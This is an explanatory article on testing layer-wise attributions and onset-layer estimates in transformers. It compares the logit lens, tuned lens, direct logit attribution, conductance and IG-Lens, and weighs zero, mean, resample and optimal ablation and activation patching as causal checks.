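# Testing layer-wise attributions and onset estimates in transformers by causal ablation

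## What is an onset layer, and why does it need an outside test?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, passes text through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. An onset layer is an estimate of the layer by which a particular prediction has formed. In a 16-layer model, an onset at layer 12 is roughly the claim that the answer has formed by layer 12 and the last four layers only refine it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, have several ways of computing the onset, and the results can differ by many layers. There is no known correct answer to compare them against, but researchers can disturb the layer an estimate identifies and see whether the prediction gets worse.

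### How a prediction builds up

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector.

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), credits MLPs with much of the recall of facts. So when a model has to finish a sentence about Vietnam's capital, it is plausible that attention carries "Vietnam" forward to the position where the answer is due and some MLP supplies "Hanoi".

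It matters that a layer *adds* to the vector and does not overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector at each position as a "residual stream" that all layers read from and write to. Call its state after layer L h_L, and call whatever layer L adds its write. Then

h_L = h_(L−1) + write_L

and, going all the way back to the token's starting vector h_0,

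h_L = h_0 + write_1 + write_2 + … + write_L.

The final state is a sum with one term per layer, so it seems natural to divide the credit among layers. Anything a layer writes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this by writing the negative of what they read.

The model turns its final state, h, into a prediction in three steps, together called the readout. Normalisation rescales h to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then turns the rescaled vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of these exponentials. The full readout is p = softmax(W_U · norm(h)), where p is the vector of probabilities.

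Of the three steps, only the unembedding preserves the sum of writes. Raising one token's logit by 2 while leaving the rest alone may raise its probability from 50% to 88%, or from 0.1% to 0.7%. The same write can therefore add a lot of probability or almost none, and any method that attributes probability to layers needs a rule for handling this.

The readout is normally applied after the last layer, but it can also be applied to an intermediate state. This method, called the logit lens, shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

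### The capital of Vietnam

Nguyen (2026) used this kind of early readout in *IG-Lens* to split a prediction's probability among layers. The example used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with 16 layers, and the question "What is the capital of Vietnam?" with the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokenizer splits "Hanoi" into "H" and "anoi", so the next token to predict after "The capital of Vietnam is" is "H".

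In the readout, all the layers up to and including layer 14 together account for about 0.3 percentage points of the probability of "H". Layer 15 adds 70 points, and layer 16 adds most of the rest. A layer-wise attribution divides the probability in this way, giving each layer one signed share. Nguyen defines the onset layer, L*, as the earliest layer by which a fixed fraction of the probability has been read out. The onset is layer 15 for "H" and layer 16 for "anoi", where layer 16 contributes 59 points. The word "capital" in the same sentence is much easier to predict because the question already contains it, and its onset is layer 12.

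That 12 means "12 or earlier", because Nguyen's table starts at layer 12 and the share it lists there includes everything from the baseline up to that point. The shares can also be negative. For example, layer 14 takes 8 points away from "capital", and layer 15 adds them back.

Knowing the onset layer helps researchers understand a model's computation and choose where to intervene. An early onset suggests that the model retrieved a fact and carried it through later layers, while a late one suggests that it put the answer together near the end. Barez and colleagues call localisation a standard first step for editing stored facts, building detectors on the model's internal states, and steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to shift behaviour. They also warn that finding the right place doesn't guarantee control. Still, a wrong onset estimate would lead researchers to intervene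 at the wrong layer.

### Readable, computed, or depended on

"The prediction forms at layer 15" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the answer becomes *readable* there, so that the readout gives "H" after layer 15 but not after layer 14. It can mean that layer 15's own attention or MLP *computes* the answer. Or it can mean that later computation *depends* on layer 15, so that intervening there would change the model's final output.

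An answer can become readable many layers after the model computes it. Suppose an MLP in layer 6 looks up "Hanoi" and writes it into the residual stream in a form the unembedding can't read. Layers 7 to 14 pass it along unchanged, and layer 15 only translates it into the output vocabulary. The answer becomes readable at layer 15, but layer 6 computed it, and erasing the stream at any point between them would make the prediction fail.

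Real models show the same kinds of gap. First, the layer at which a completion becomes readable depends on the lens used. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes the "best of times" line from Dickens, and compares the logit lens with the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer's state before the readout. Switching to the tuned lens moves the visible onset six layers earlier, even though the model is unchanged, so any onset defined by readability must be reported with the lens that was used.

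Where a model computes an answer is harder to establish, because an answer that appears at one layer may have come from elsewhere. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines this in a Llama model working out which weekday falls a given number of days after another. The answer appears at the last token around layer 18, where it could have been either computed or copied in. By swapping states between prompts, the study finds that the number of days reaches the last token by layer 15 and that the starting day seems to arrive only at about layer 18. The two inputs arrive separately, which is decent evidence that the model adds them there. In contrast, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found that the layer where intervening worked best was passing on a decision it had received from earlier layers.

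Evidence on dependence comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which uses a task much like the Vietnam example, in which a Llama model has to name a country's capital. The experiment injects a vector that represents the task ("give the capital") rather than any particular answer. The injection works best at about layer 5, but the logit lens first finds the answer at about layer 30, so an editor who relied on the lens would intervene about 25 layers too late. The layer where an injection works best need not be the layer the model relies on without one. Still, the gap is too wide to assume that the layer where an answer becomes readable is the right place to intervene. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar split in multimodal models and finds "no a priori reason" for the two layers to be the same.

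A claim of dependence also has to specify which output depends on the state. In an exploratory experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote out its reasoning about several candidate answers. Swapping its layer-20 state just before it named a candidate had a large effect on which candidate it named next, but little detectable effect on its final answer, which changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

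### Why shares that add up prove so little

Nguyen's shares add up to the total change in the token's probability, to within rounding error. This property, called completeness, does not by itself show that the shares are right.

The sum of the layers' shares can't serve as an outside test of an onset layer. Each share is the readout's probability for the answer after a layer minus its probability before that layer, so the shares always add up to the last probability minus the first. If we replace the state after layer 13 with random numbers in this calculation, the shares of layers 13 and 14 will change, perhaps greatly, but the total will stay the same because whatever one share gains, the other loses. The sum therefore can't show that the answer was readable at layer 13 or any other intermediate layer. The readout itself can show this for a given lens, but the sum adds no further evidence.

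The sum also cannot show which layer did the computing. In the invented case above, layer 6 computes the translation, but layer 15 would receive all the attribution and layer 6 none, and the attributions would still add up to the correct total.

The problem is more fundamental for dependence. The readout contains no attention and no MLP, so the shares carry no information about what later layers do with a state. Two models could pass through exactly the same states on the Vietnam prompt, and so have identical shares, yet react quite differently to a disturbance at layer 12. Nguyen acknowledges that the method deliberately leaves out any effect a layer has through later layers in order to get an exact sum.

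The same problem arises in attribution to *input* features, such as the words of a prompt or the pixels of an image. In a survey of those methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the completeness check "trivial for methods satisfying it as axiom". The strongest result is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, where Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear (roughly, if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit for its own function). They proved that for reasonably rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when a feature changes, so a feature with zero credit may matter a lot and one with positive credit may push the output down.

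The theorem concerns input features, so it doesn't strictly cover layers. It is also a worst-case result, so shares may still be informative about the models people actually train. The remedy still applies to layers. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the question is concrete, running the model many times with changes made can work better than the elaborate attribution.

There are few other ways to check an onset estimate. With a photograph, someone can at least draw a box around the dog and check whether the attribution falls inside it. But no engineer assigned the capital of Vietnam to a layer, and training left no record of where the fact went. Nguyen writes that onset "has no intrinsic ground truth", so an estimate has to be tested through a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

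### Disturb the layer and see

The two main ways to disturb a layer are ablation and activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that lacks the output's information about the input, such as zeros or an average, and measures how far the prediction falls. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it took when the model ran on a different, deliberately chosen input.

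Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with two landmarks. Without patching, the model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". When they take the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower and insert it into the Colosseum run at the same layer, the model predicts "Paris". The logit lens, applied to that same state, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. For Hanoi, one could patch in a state from a sentence about Japan and check whether the model predicts "Tokyo".

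A patch like this swaps the whole state, including everything the lower layers wrote. If it works at layer 15, the information was in the residual stream at that layer, but it may have been there since layer 6. Measuring layer 15's own contribution requires disturbing only what that layer writes.

Nguyen proposed a basic test that takes little compute, but had not run it. If layer L matters as much as the estimate implies, disturbing L should lower the probability of the predicted token more than disturbing a layer with little credit. For "H", knocking out layer 15, which has 70 points, should lower that probability more than knocking out layer 13, whose share rounds to zero. If it doesn't, the result counts against the estimate.

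Whether an ablation result counts against an onset estimate depends on what the estimate is meant to show. Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on a layer, and more careful ablation can provide some evidence about where the model computes the answer. It can't refute the narrower claim that the answer is readable by layer 15. But that claim doesn't serve most of the purposes for which researchers want an onset layer, since someone editing the model needs to know where a change will take effect.

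Versions of this comparison are already in use. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) studies how the instructions placed before a conversation change a model's internal states. It picks the five layers whose states change most and the five whose states change least, then patches each set with states from a run without the instructions. A model passes if patching the most-changed layers shifts the share of code-like lines in its output by over 0.01 more than patching the least-changed layers does. That threshold is low for a test with ten coding questions per model. Patching the least-changed layers also replaces each state with a near copy of itself, which has little effect, so part of the pass comes from the difference in the size of the two disturbances.

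## How is credit divided among layers and turned into an onset estimate?

An onset estimate needs a measure and a rule. The measure gives each layer a number, such as the probability of "Hanoi" in an early readout. The rule picks a layer from those numbers, such as the first where the probability passes 50%. Changing either can move the estimate by several layers, even when the model and prompt stay the same.

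### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's own readout to the state after layer L and looks up the probability of one target token t, usually the token that the model goes on to output. Call that probability f(h_L):

f(h_L) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L))_t

At the last layer, this is the model's real output probability.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, applied the logit lens to short family stories that break off just before a word like "daughter" or "grandson". In all the models they tested, the largest with 14 billion parameters, such words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In almost all of the models, the probability of those words then dipped in the final layers. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the right answer ranked first for up to 50% of the longest stories at intermediate layers,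 but for only 10% at the last layer. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the prompts didn't follow the model's expected format. Even so, an onset rule has to handle answers that become readable and then fade.

The logit lens also assumes that intermediate layers store information along the same directions as the last layer. If they don't, the readout can be noise even when the layer contains the information. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that rare tokens dominate the logit lens's top predictions in early layers, and concludes that those predictions are hard to trust.

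The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, introduced as a less brittle alternative, corrects each state before reading it:

f_tuned(h_L) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_L + A_L·h_L + b_L))_t

Each layer L has its own matrix A_L and vector b_L. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output, while the model stays frozen.

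The correction tends to make predictions readable earlier. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model, with layers numbered 0 to 11. Both lenses reach 39.0% accuracy at the last layer. The tuned lens first reaches half of that accuracy at layer 7 and the logit lens at layer 8. The gap is wider for a quarter of that accuracy, which the tuned lens first reaches at layer 2 and the logit lens at layer 6. In this model, the choice of lens therefore matters more when the threshold for calling a prediction "formed" is lower.

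The tuned lens can date a prediction too early because it is trained to match the model's final output. Its correction can learn that states of a certain kind usually end in a certain answer, even if later layers still have to compute that answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the objection that, on prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. The logit lens can err in the other direction and date a prediction too late. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state was to being directly readable, not what it would become after more processing.

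### Dividing up the logit

Both lenses measure how close the prediction is to the final one after each layer. Direct logit attribution measures how much each layer adds to the prediction. This is possible because the final state is the sum of the starting vector and all the layers' writes.

In Llama models, normalisation divides the state by its root-mean-square size, r, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Fold those constants into the unembedding row for token t and call the result u_t. With n layers, the token's logit is then

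logit_t = u_t·h_n / r_n = (u_t·h_0 + u_t·write_1 + … + u_t·write_n) / r_n

and layer L's attribution is u_t·write_L / r_n. These attributions, plus the starting vector's term, add up exactly to the logit.

The method treats r_n, the size of the final state, as a constant ("frozen normalisation"), even though r_n depends on every layer's write. If a layer writes a large vector at right angles to u_t, its attribution for token t is zero. But the write makes the final state bigger, so normalisation shrinks the other layers' contributions. Removing that layer would therefore change the logit, even though the layer has no credit.

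Summing the direct logit attribution terms through layer L gives u_t·h_L / r_n, while the logit lens computes u_t·h_L / r_L. The two differ only by the factor r_L / r_n, which is the same for every token, so they always rank the tokens in the same order. An onset rule that depends only on the top-ranked token therefore gives the same onset for both, but a rule that uses the logit's size or the token's probability may give different onsets.

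Logits and probabilities can also give different answers about when a prediction forms. For example, a 16-layer model might raise the target's logit by 1 at every layer and leave all other logits unchanged, so that the target's log-odds climb from −12 to +4. Measured in logits, every layer gets the same credit, and the rise is half complete at layer 8. But the target's probability at layer 8 is only 1.8%. It reaches half its final value of 98% at layer 12, and layers 11 to 14 together account for 76 of the 98 percentage points. Layer 8 is a reasonable onset estimate if onset means the point where half the evidence has arrived, and layer 12 is reasonable if it means the point where the model would probably be right if it stopped there.

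Nguyen recommends this kind of decomposition for finding a layer's total causal effect, which seems to be a mistake. The formula has no term for how later layers respond to a layer's output, so it captures only the direct effect, which goes straight through the residual stream to the readout. Finding the total effect requires perturbing the layer and rerunning the later layers.

### Conductance

Layer conductance does take the later layers into account. It builds on integrated gradients, a method for attributing a model's output to its inputs. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline, x′, to the real input, x, and adds up how much each part of the input changes the output along the way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the idea to units inside the network. For a hidden unit y and an output F, conductance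 is

Cond_y = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)·(∂y/∂x_i) da

where a runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Roughly, a unit gets credit if it changes along the path and the output is sensitive to that change.

This works well for comparing units within a layer, but it can't divide a prediction among layers. By the chain rule, the conductance terms for all the units in a layer combine into the rate at which F changes along the path, so the layer's total conductance is F(x) − F(x′). This holds for any layer through which all the information passes, which includes the full residual stream after every layer of a transformer. Each layer therefore gets credit for the entire prediction, and in a 16-layer model the layers' totals add up to 16 times the actual change.

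Nguyen rejects conductance for a different reason, claiming that each layer has its own baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues define conductance with only one baseline, at the input. Nguyen is still correct that the layers' terms don't add up to the change in the prediction.

### IG-Lens and why its shares add up

IG-Lens also uses integrated gradients, but it moves through the model's internal states and not its inputs. The user first chooses some layers. Call their states s_1, s_2, …, s_k, where s_k is always the final state, and put a baseline s_0 in front of them. The baseline is either an average of hidden states over the sequence or a vector of zeros. IG-Lens then moves in a straight line from each state to the next and credits each stretch to the layer where it ends:

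share_j = ∫₀¹ ∇f(s_(j−1) + a·d_j) · d_j da, where d_j = s_j − s_(j−1)

Here f is again the readout's probability for the target token, and ∇f is its gradient.

The integral looks complicated but has a simple value. The expression inside it is the rate at which f changes as a goes from 0 to 1. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so

share_j = f(s_j) − f(s_(j−1))

When we add up the shares, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

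[f(s_1) − f(s_0)] + [f(s_2) − f(s_1)] + … + [f(s_k) − f(s_(k−1))] = f(s_k) − f(s_0)

Everything cancels except the last term and the first. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and it is the whole proof of completeness.

f(s_j) is what the logit lens computes, so a layer's share is its logit-lens probability minus that of the previous chosen layer. Any smooth path between the same two states would give the same result as the straight line.

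The number of steps doesn't matter either. Nguyen's preferred estimator cuts each stretch into m steps and adds up the change in f over each step. These changes also telescope, so one step is enough. Nguyen found identical results for m = 4 and m = 64, up to floating-point error. A researcher can therefore skip the integral, run the logit lens at each chosen layer and subtract. This also takes less compute, because every extra step requires computing scores for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

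IG-Lens uses the same probabilities as the logit lens, so it inherits the logit lens's weaknesses. Nguyen criticises the logit lens as biased and non-monotone, meaning that its probabilities can fall as well as rise with depth.

Subtracting successive layers' tuned-lens probabilities would also give shares that add up exactly, as IG-Lens does, provided the last layer uses the model's own readout.

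### From shares to a single layer

Nguyen describes two rules for turning shares into an onset. Both use a fraction φ, which the released code sets to 0.5 by default.

The rule in the code ignores signs. It takes the absolute value of each share and picks the first chosen layer where the running total reaches φ of the grand total:

|share_1| + … + |share_j| ≥ φ · (|share_1| + … + |share_k|)

Nguyen calls this rule preliminary and prefers a signed one for future evaluation. The signed rule picks the first layer where the ordinary running total reaches a fraction φ of the net change and stays there through every later chosen layer.

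The signed rule simplifies a lot. The running total through layer j is f(s_j) − f(s_0), because everything in between cancels. Substitute that in, assume that the final probability is above the baseline, and the rule becomes: find the earliest chosen layer from which

f(s_i) ≥ φ · f(s_k) + (1 − φ) · f(s_0)

holds at that layer and at all later ones. In other words, the onset is the point where the logit-lens probability crosses a threshold for good.

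The baseline barely affects the threshold. In three rows that Nguyen printed with the code, the baseline probability is about 0.01%, which moves the threshold by about 0.005 percentage points. A baseline of zeros would matter even less in a Llama model, because all logits would be equal and each token would get a probability of about 1 in 128,000. For "H", whose final probability is about 98.4%, the rule amounts to finding where the logit lens probability goes above 49% and stays there.

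The signed IG-Lens onset is itself a lens crossing, which undercuts much of the advantage that Nguyen claims. The paper suggests that onsets based on lens crossings misplace tokens whose probability rises and falls, and that IG-Lens does not. Only the requirement to stay above the threshold helps with such tokens, and anyone using the logit lens can add that requirement without computing any shares. If a trajectory never drops back below the threshold, the IG-Lens onset and the ordinary crossing at the same threshold are the same layer.

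Shares still have some modest advantages. They are a convenient way to display changes, and a negative share makes a drop easy to spot, though a plot of the logit lens shows the same drop. Onsets computed from shares can also differ from onsets computed in logits, as the 16-layer example showed, and Nguyen's proposed ablation test could still distinguish between the two.

### The Hanoi example, reworked

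Nguyen's results for "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." show how much the rule matters. The table below converts the published shares into running totals, in percentage points above the baseline. These totals nearly equal the logit-lens probabilities. The last two columns apply the signed rule with fractions of 50% and 90%.

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Onset at 50% | Onset at 90% |
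|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 72.3 | 93.6 | 15 | 16 |
| capital | 95.9 | 99.2 | 91.1 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 12 | 12 |
| of | 97.3 | 97.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Vietnam | 50.4 | 54.5 | 68.9 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 12 | 16 |
| is | 2.9 | 78.2 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 13 | 14 |
| H | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 70.7 | 98.4 | 15 | 16 |
| anoi | 2.5 | 4.0 | 22.0 | 41.0 | 100.0 | 16 | 16 |
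| . | 0.1 | 4.8 | 42.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 15 | 15 |

"Anoi" has 41 points after layer 15, just short of half, so its onset is layer 16, which adds 59 points. If the threshold were 40% instead of half, the onset would be layer 15.

The onset estimate for "Vietnam" is even more sensitive to the chosen fraction. The prediction passes the 50% mark at layer 12 by less than half a point. Raising the fraction to 60% moves the onset to layer 14, and raising it to 90% moves it to layer 16. The probability climbs gradually over all five layers, so no single layer stands out as where the prediction forms.

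For "capital", layer 12 is only the latest possible onset, because Nguyen chose no layer below it. The logit lens is already at about 96% at that layer, so the true crossing may be several layers earlier. The same applies to "of" and, at the 50% threshold, to "Vietnam".

Leaving out a middle layer can also shift the onsets. Without layer 15, its credit would pass to layer 16, and the onsets of "The", "H" and the full stop would all move from 15 to 16. If the user doesn't list any layers, the code picks six, evenly spaced. In an 80-layer model, that leaves gaps of a dozen layers or more, which limits the precision of the onset. Running the logit lens at every layer takes little compute, so there is not much reason to skip any.

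The absolute and signed rules agree on all eight tokens at 50%, but at 90% they disagree on "capital". The signed rule still gives layer 12, since the probability never falls below 90% after that. The absolute rule gives layer 14, because it counts that layer's 8-point drop in the probability of "capital" as much towards the total as an 8-point rise. Testing that onset by ablation would mean checking whether the prediction gets worse without the only layer that lowered its probability.

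### Rules that use more than one token's probability

Some onset rules don't depend on a fraction of one token's probability. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines a token's "settling layer" as the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays the same as the last layer's. This can give an earlier onset than Nguyen's rule. For example, the readout gives "anoi" 41% at layer 15. If no other token had more, "anoi" would already be the top prediction there, one layer before it reaches half its final probability.

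In five of the six models in that study, the mean settling depth is below the median. Most tokens settle near the top of the stack, and a few settle much earlier. An estimate that named one of the last few layers for every token would therefore often be close, but it would give little information about any particular prediction.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a token as settled when the whole probability distribution at a layer is close enough to the final one. The top token may be fixed long before that, while the model is still shifting probability among the alternatives. This rule suits a study of how much processing a token gets, but it may give too late a layer for the point where "Hanoi" becomes the answer.

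### Same model, different instrument

The "best of times" example looks like the clearest case of an onset moving with the lens. The tuned lens made the path to "worst" visible at layer 3, and the logit lens only at layers 9 to 11. This six-layer shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single prompt and because *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reads the two lenses at partly different positions. It always reads the logit lens at the final position, but it reads the tuned lens at whichever position looks most relevant for each write. Some of what appears early, such as an attention head in layer 5 that picks up "ever" and "imaginable", comes from an earlier word in the sentence.

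"Worst" itself appears at layer 3 at the final position, as the fifth-ranked token in the MLP's output. It then drops out of the listed top five and doesn't return until layer 9. A rule requiring it to stay in the top five would reject layer 3 under the tuned lens as well. The early appearance may still be a first step towards the answer, even though the prediction hasn't settled by then.

The choice of lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can help explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. This check was exploratory and used one random seed.

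Comparisons between onsets seem more reliable than the onsets themselves. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five Pythia models a copying task and found that predictions of rare tokens converged later than predictions of common ones. They then trained tuned lenses to check that this wasn't an artefact of the logit lens. Rare tokens still converged later in all five models, but the size of the gap changed. In the largest model it shrank from 28% of the model's depth to 21%, and in the second largest it grew from 11% to 14%. We would expect comparisons to be more reliable because if a lens dates every prediction three layers too early, the error cancels when we subtract one onset from another, but not when we use a single onset to decide which layer to ablate.

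A newer instrument, the Jacobian lens, changes what the readout measures. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in 2026. For each layer, the method estimates how a small change in the state would affect the final-layer states at the same position and at all later positions, and averages this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J_L that stands in for all the remaining layers:

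lens(h_L) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_L · h_L))

Because the average includes later positions, a high score for "Hanoi" means that the state tends to make the model output "Hanoi" at some point, perhaps several words later. This helps find intermediate ideas. When a Claude model counted to five after an instruction to introspect, words about thoughts and consciousness ranked high until the last few layers, where the readout switched to the next token. But because the scores also reflect later outputs, a Jacobian-lens onset doesn't estimate the layer where the next-token prediction forms. The readouts are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

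The R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens, computes J_L differently to limit the build-up of errors, and gives clearer early readouts. On a prompt about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the Jacobian lens. An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage in two small GPT-2 models failed. The Jacobian lens recovered the model's next token less well than the plain logit lens at 33 of 34 layers. The logit lens does unusually well on GPT-2, so this result may not carry over to larger models.

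Onsets can also differ because researchers track different signals. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a 24-layer Qwen model questions and two documents that supported different answers. They used three signals to measure when the model came to favour one document on the same 30 items. The median onset was 4.5 for the logit lens's preference between the first tokens of the two answers, 11 for a signal from selected MLP neurons, and 15 for a signal from attention alone.

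Part of this spread comes from how the signals work. The first signal compares only two tokens, so one can lead at layer 4 even when both have a tiny probability and an unrelated word ranks first. Nguyen's rule would not count that as an onset. Most of the selected MLP neurons are in layers 11 to 14, so a median of 11 is unsurprising. Assefa and Cho interpret the MLP signal as a later sign of commitment rather than the first place where the preference exists. If ablation did the most damage at layer 11, it would match only one of the three onsets, although all three come from the same model answering the same questions.

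## What does removing or replacing a layer's output measure?

Different ways of ablating a layer can give different estimates of how much the layer matters. In each, a researcher replaces what layer L adds to the residual stream, leaves the earlier layers' contributions unchanged and runs the later layers on the altered stream.

The table below lists the main options. The run on the prompt of interest is usually called "clean" and the run on a contrasting prompt "corrupted", although the corrupted prompt is often an ordinary sentence. For the Hanoi example, the corrupted prompt could be the same question about Japan.

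| Method | What replaces layer L's write | Question it answers | What it leaves of the layer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Does the prediction survive without the layer? | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | The layer's average write over reference prompts | Does the prediction depend on what the layer adds for this prompt in particular? | Whatever the layer adds on average |
| Resample ablation | The layer's write on another prompt, drawn at random | The same, but with a write that the model really produces | Whatever the two prompts happen to share |
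| Optimal ablation | The fixed vector that does the least damage on average | How well could the model do with no information from the layer? | Nothing specific to the prompt |
| Patching, corrupted into clean | The layer's write in the corrupted run | Is the layer's information about the difference between the prompts necessary? | Whatever the prompts have in common |
| Patching, clean into corrupted | The layer's write in the clean run | Is that information sufficient? | The whole clean write, in an otherwise corrupted run |

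### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation sets the layer's write to zero, so that h_L = h_(L−1). This amounts to skipping the layer, and it requires no other prompts. But zero is not a neutral value. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split the output of an attention head into two parts, and the same split works for a whole layer:

write_L(x) = μ_L + δ_L(x)

The layer's write on prompt x is the sum of two parts: μ_L, its average write over a set of reference prompts, and δ_L(x), the difference between its write on x and that average. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the write with μ_L, so it removes only δ_L(x).

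The constant part of a layer's output matters because later layers were trained with it present. Suppose layer 6 adds the same large vector on every prompt. Skipping layer 6 gives layers 7 to 16 inputs unlike any they had in training, so "Hanoi" may lose probability even if layer 6 doesn't use the word "Vietnam". Mean ablation keeps the vector, and the model still predicts "Hanoi".

The two methods should therefore agree when μ_L is small. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a 2025 paper, supports this. It ablated the 1% of units most involved in grammatical agreement, replacing their activations first with zeros and then with their averages. In most of the models, including Llama and Mistral, the average activations were close to zero, and the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero,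 the correlation was 0.541. These results are for individual units, so a researcher who wants to skip whole layers would have to measure the average write in their own model.

Mean ablation depends on the choice of reference prompts. If all of them ask about Vietnam, the average write still contains whatever the layer adds about Hanoi. If the only reference prompt is the one under test, the average is the original write and the drop is zero. Reference prompts about the capitals of many countries would avoid this, but they would leave in place anything the layer adds simply because the question asks for a capital.

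Good reference prompts can be hard to find for open-ended maths problems, which Park and colleagues studied, because the prompts differ in length and in how far the reasoning has progressed. In a pilot, they mean-ablated five attention heads that they had linked to reasoning, and then five heads from the base model. Both ablations cut the score from about 60 to about 50. The researchers chose zero ablation for the main experiments as a deliberately harsh test, and interpreted large drops only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when they are removed completely. The pilot doesn't clearly show that mean ablation is unsuitable, because the two groups of heads may matter about equally.

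### Resample and optimal ablation

An average of many writes may not resemble any real one. Resample ablation avoids this by substituting the layer's actual write from another prompt. The new write can still clash with the rest of the residual stream. If the other prompt is a question about Japan, layer 6 may supply "Tokyo" while the other layers' writes still concern Vietnam.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a layer's output can lower performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the layer supplied about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. A test of a layer's importance should measure deletion, but the drop in performance includes the effects of both.

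Their solution was to search for the constant vector a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original model's:

a* = argmin over a of E_x[ loss(model with write_L = a, original model) ]

No method that uses a replacement unrelated to the input can do less damage than the best constant, averaged over the prompts of a chosen task. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so they can't do less damage than the best one. Resample ablation in effect draws a constant at random, so its average damage is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

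Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. By their argument, almost 90% of the typical damage from zero ablation was not caused by losing information about the sentence.

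An onset test compares layers, so their ranking matters more than the size of the damage. Li and Janson considered the best earlier method to be replacing each component's output with its output on a matched sentence with different names. Optimal ablation ranked the components most like this method, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The methods disagree substantially, though this result comes from one task in one small, old model.

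Optimal ablation requires a separate training run for each layer, and a* need not resemble a real write. Like mean ablation, it can also understate a layer's effect when the set of prompts is narrow. If the task contains only the Hanoi question, the best constant is the layer's own write, so ablating the layer appears to do no damage.

### Patching in two directions

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the prompt that supplies the replacement activations, and so controls what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that deal with the language.

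Patching can't detect the effect of information that the two prompts share. If the clean prompt is the Hanoi question and the corrupted prompt is the same question about Japan, a layer that only encodes the request for a capital should write nearly the same vector in both runs. Swapping its outputs then changes little, however important the layer is. Testing that layer requires a different corrupted prompt, such as a question about Vietnam's currency. Patching does tend to keep the model closer to its normal activations than ablation does, because both outputs come from real runs in similar contexts.

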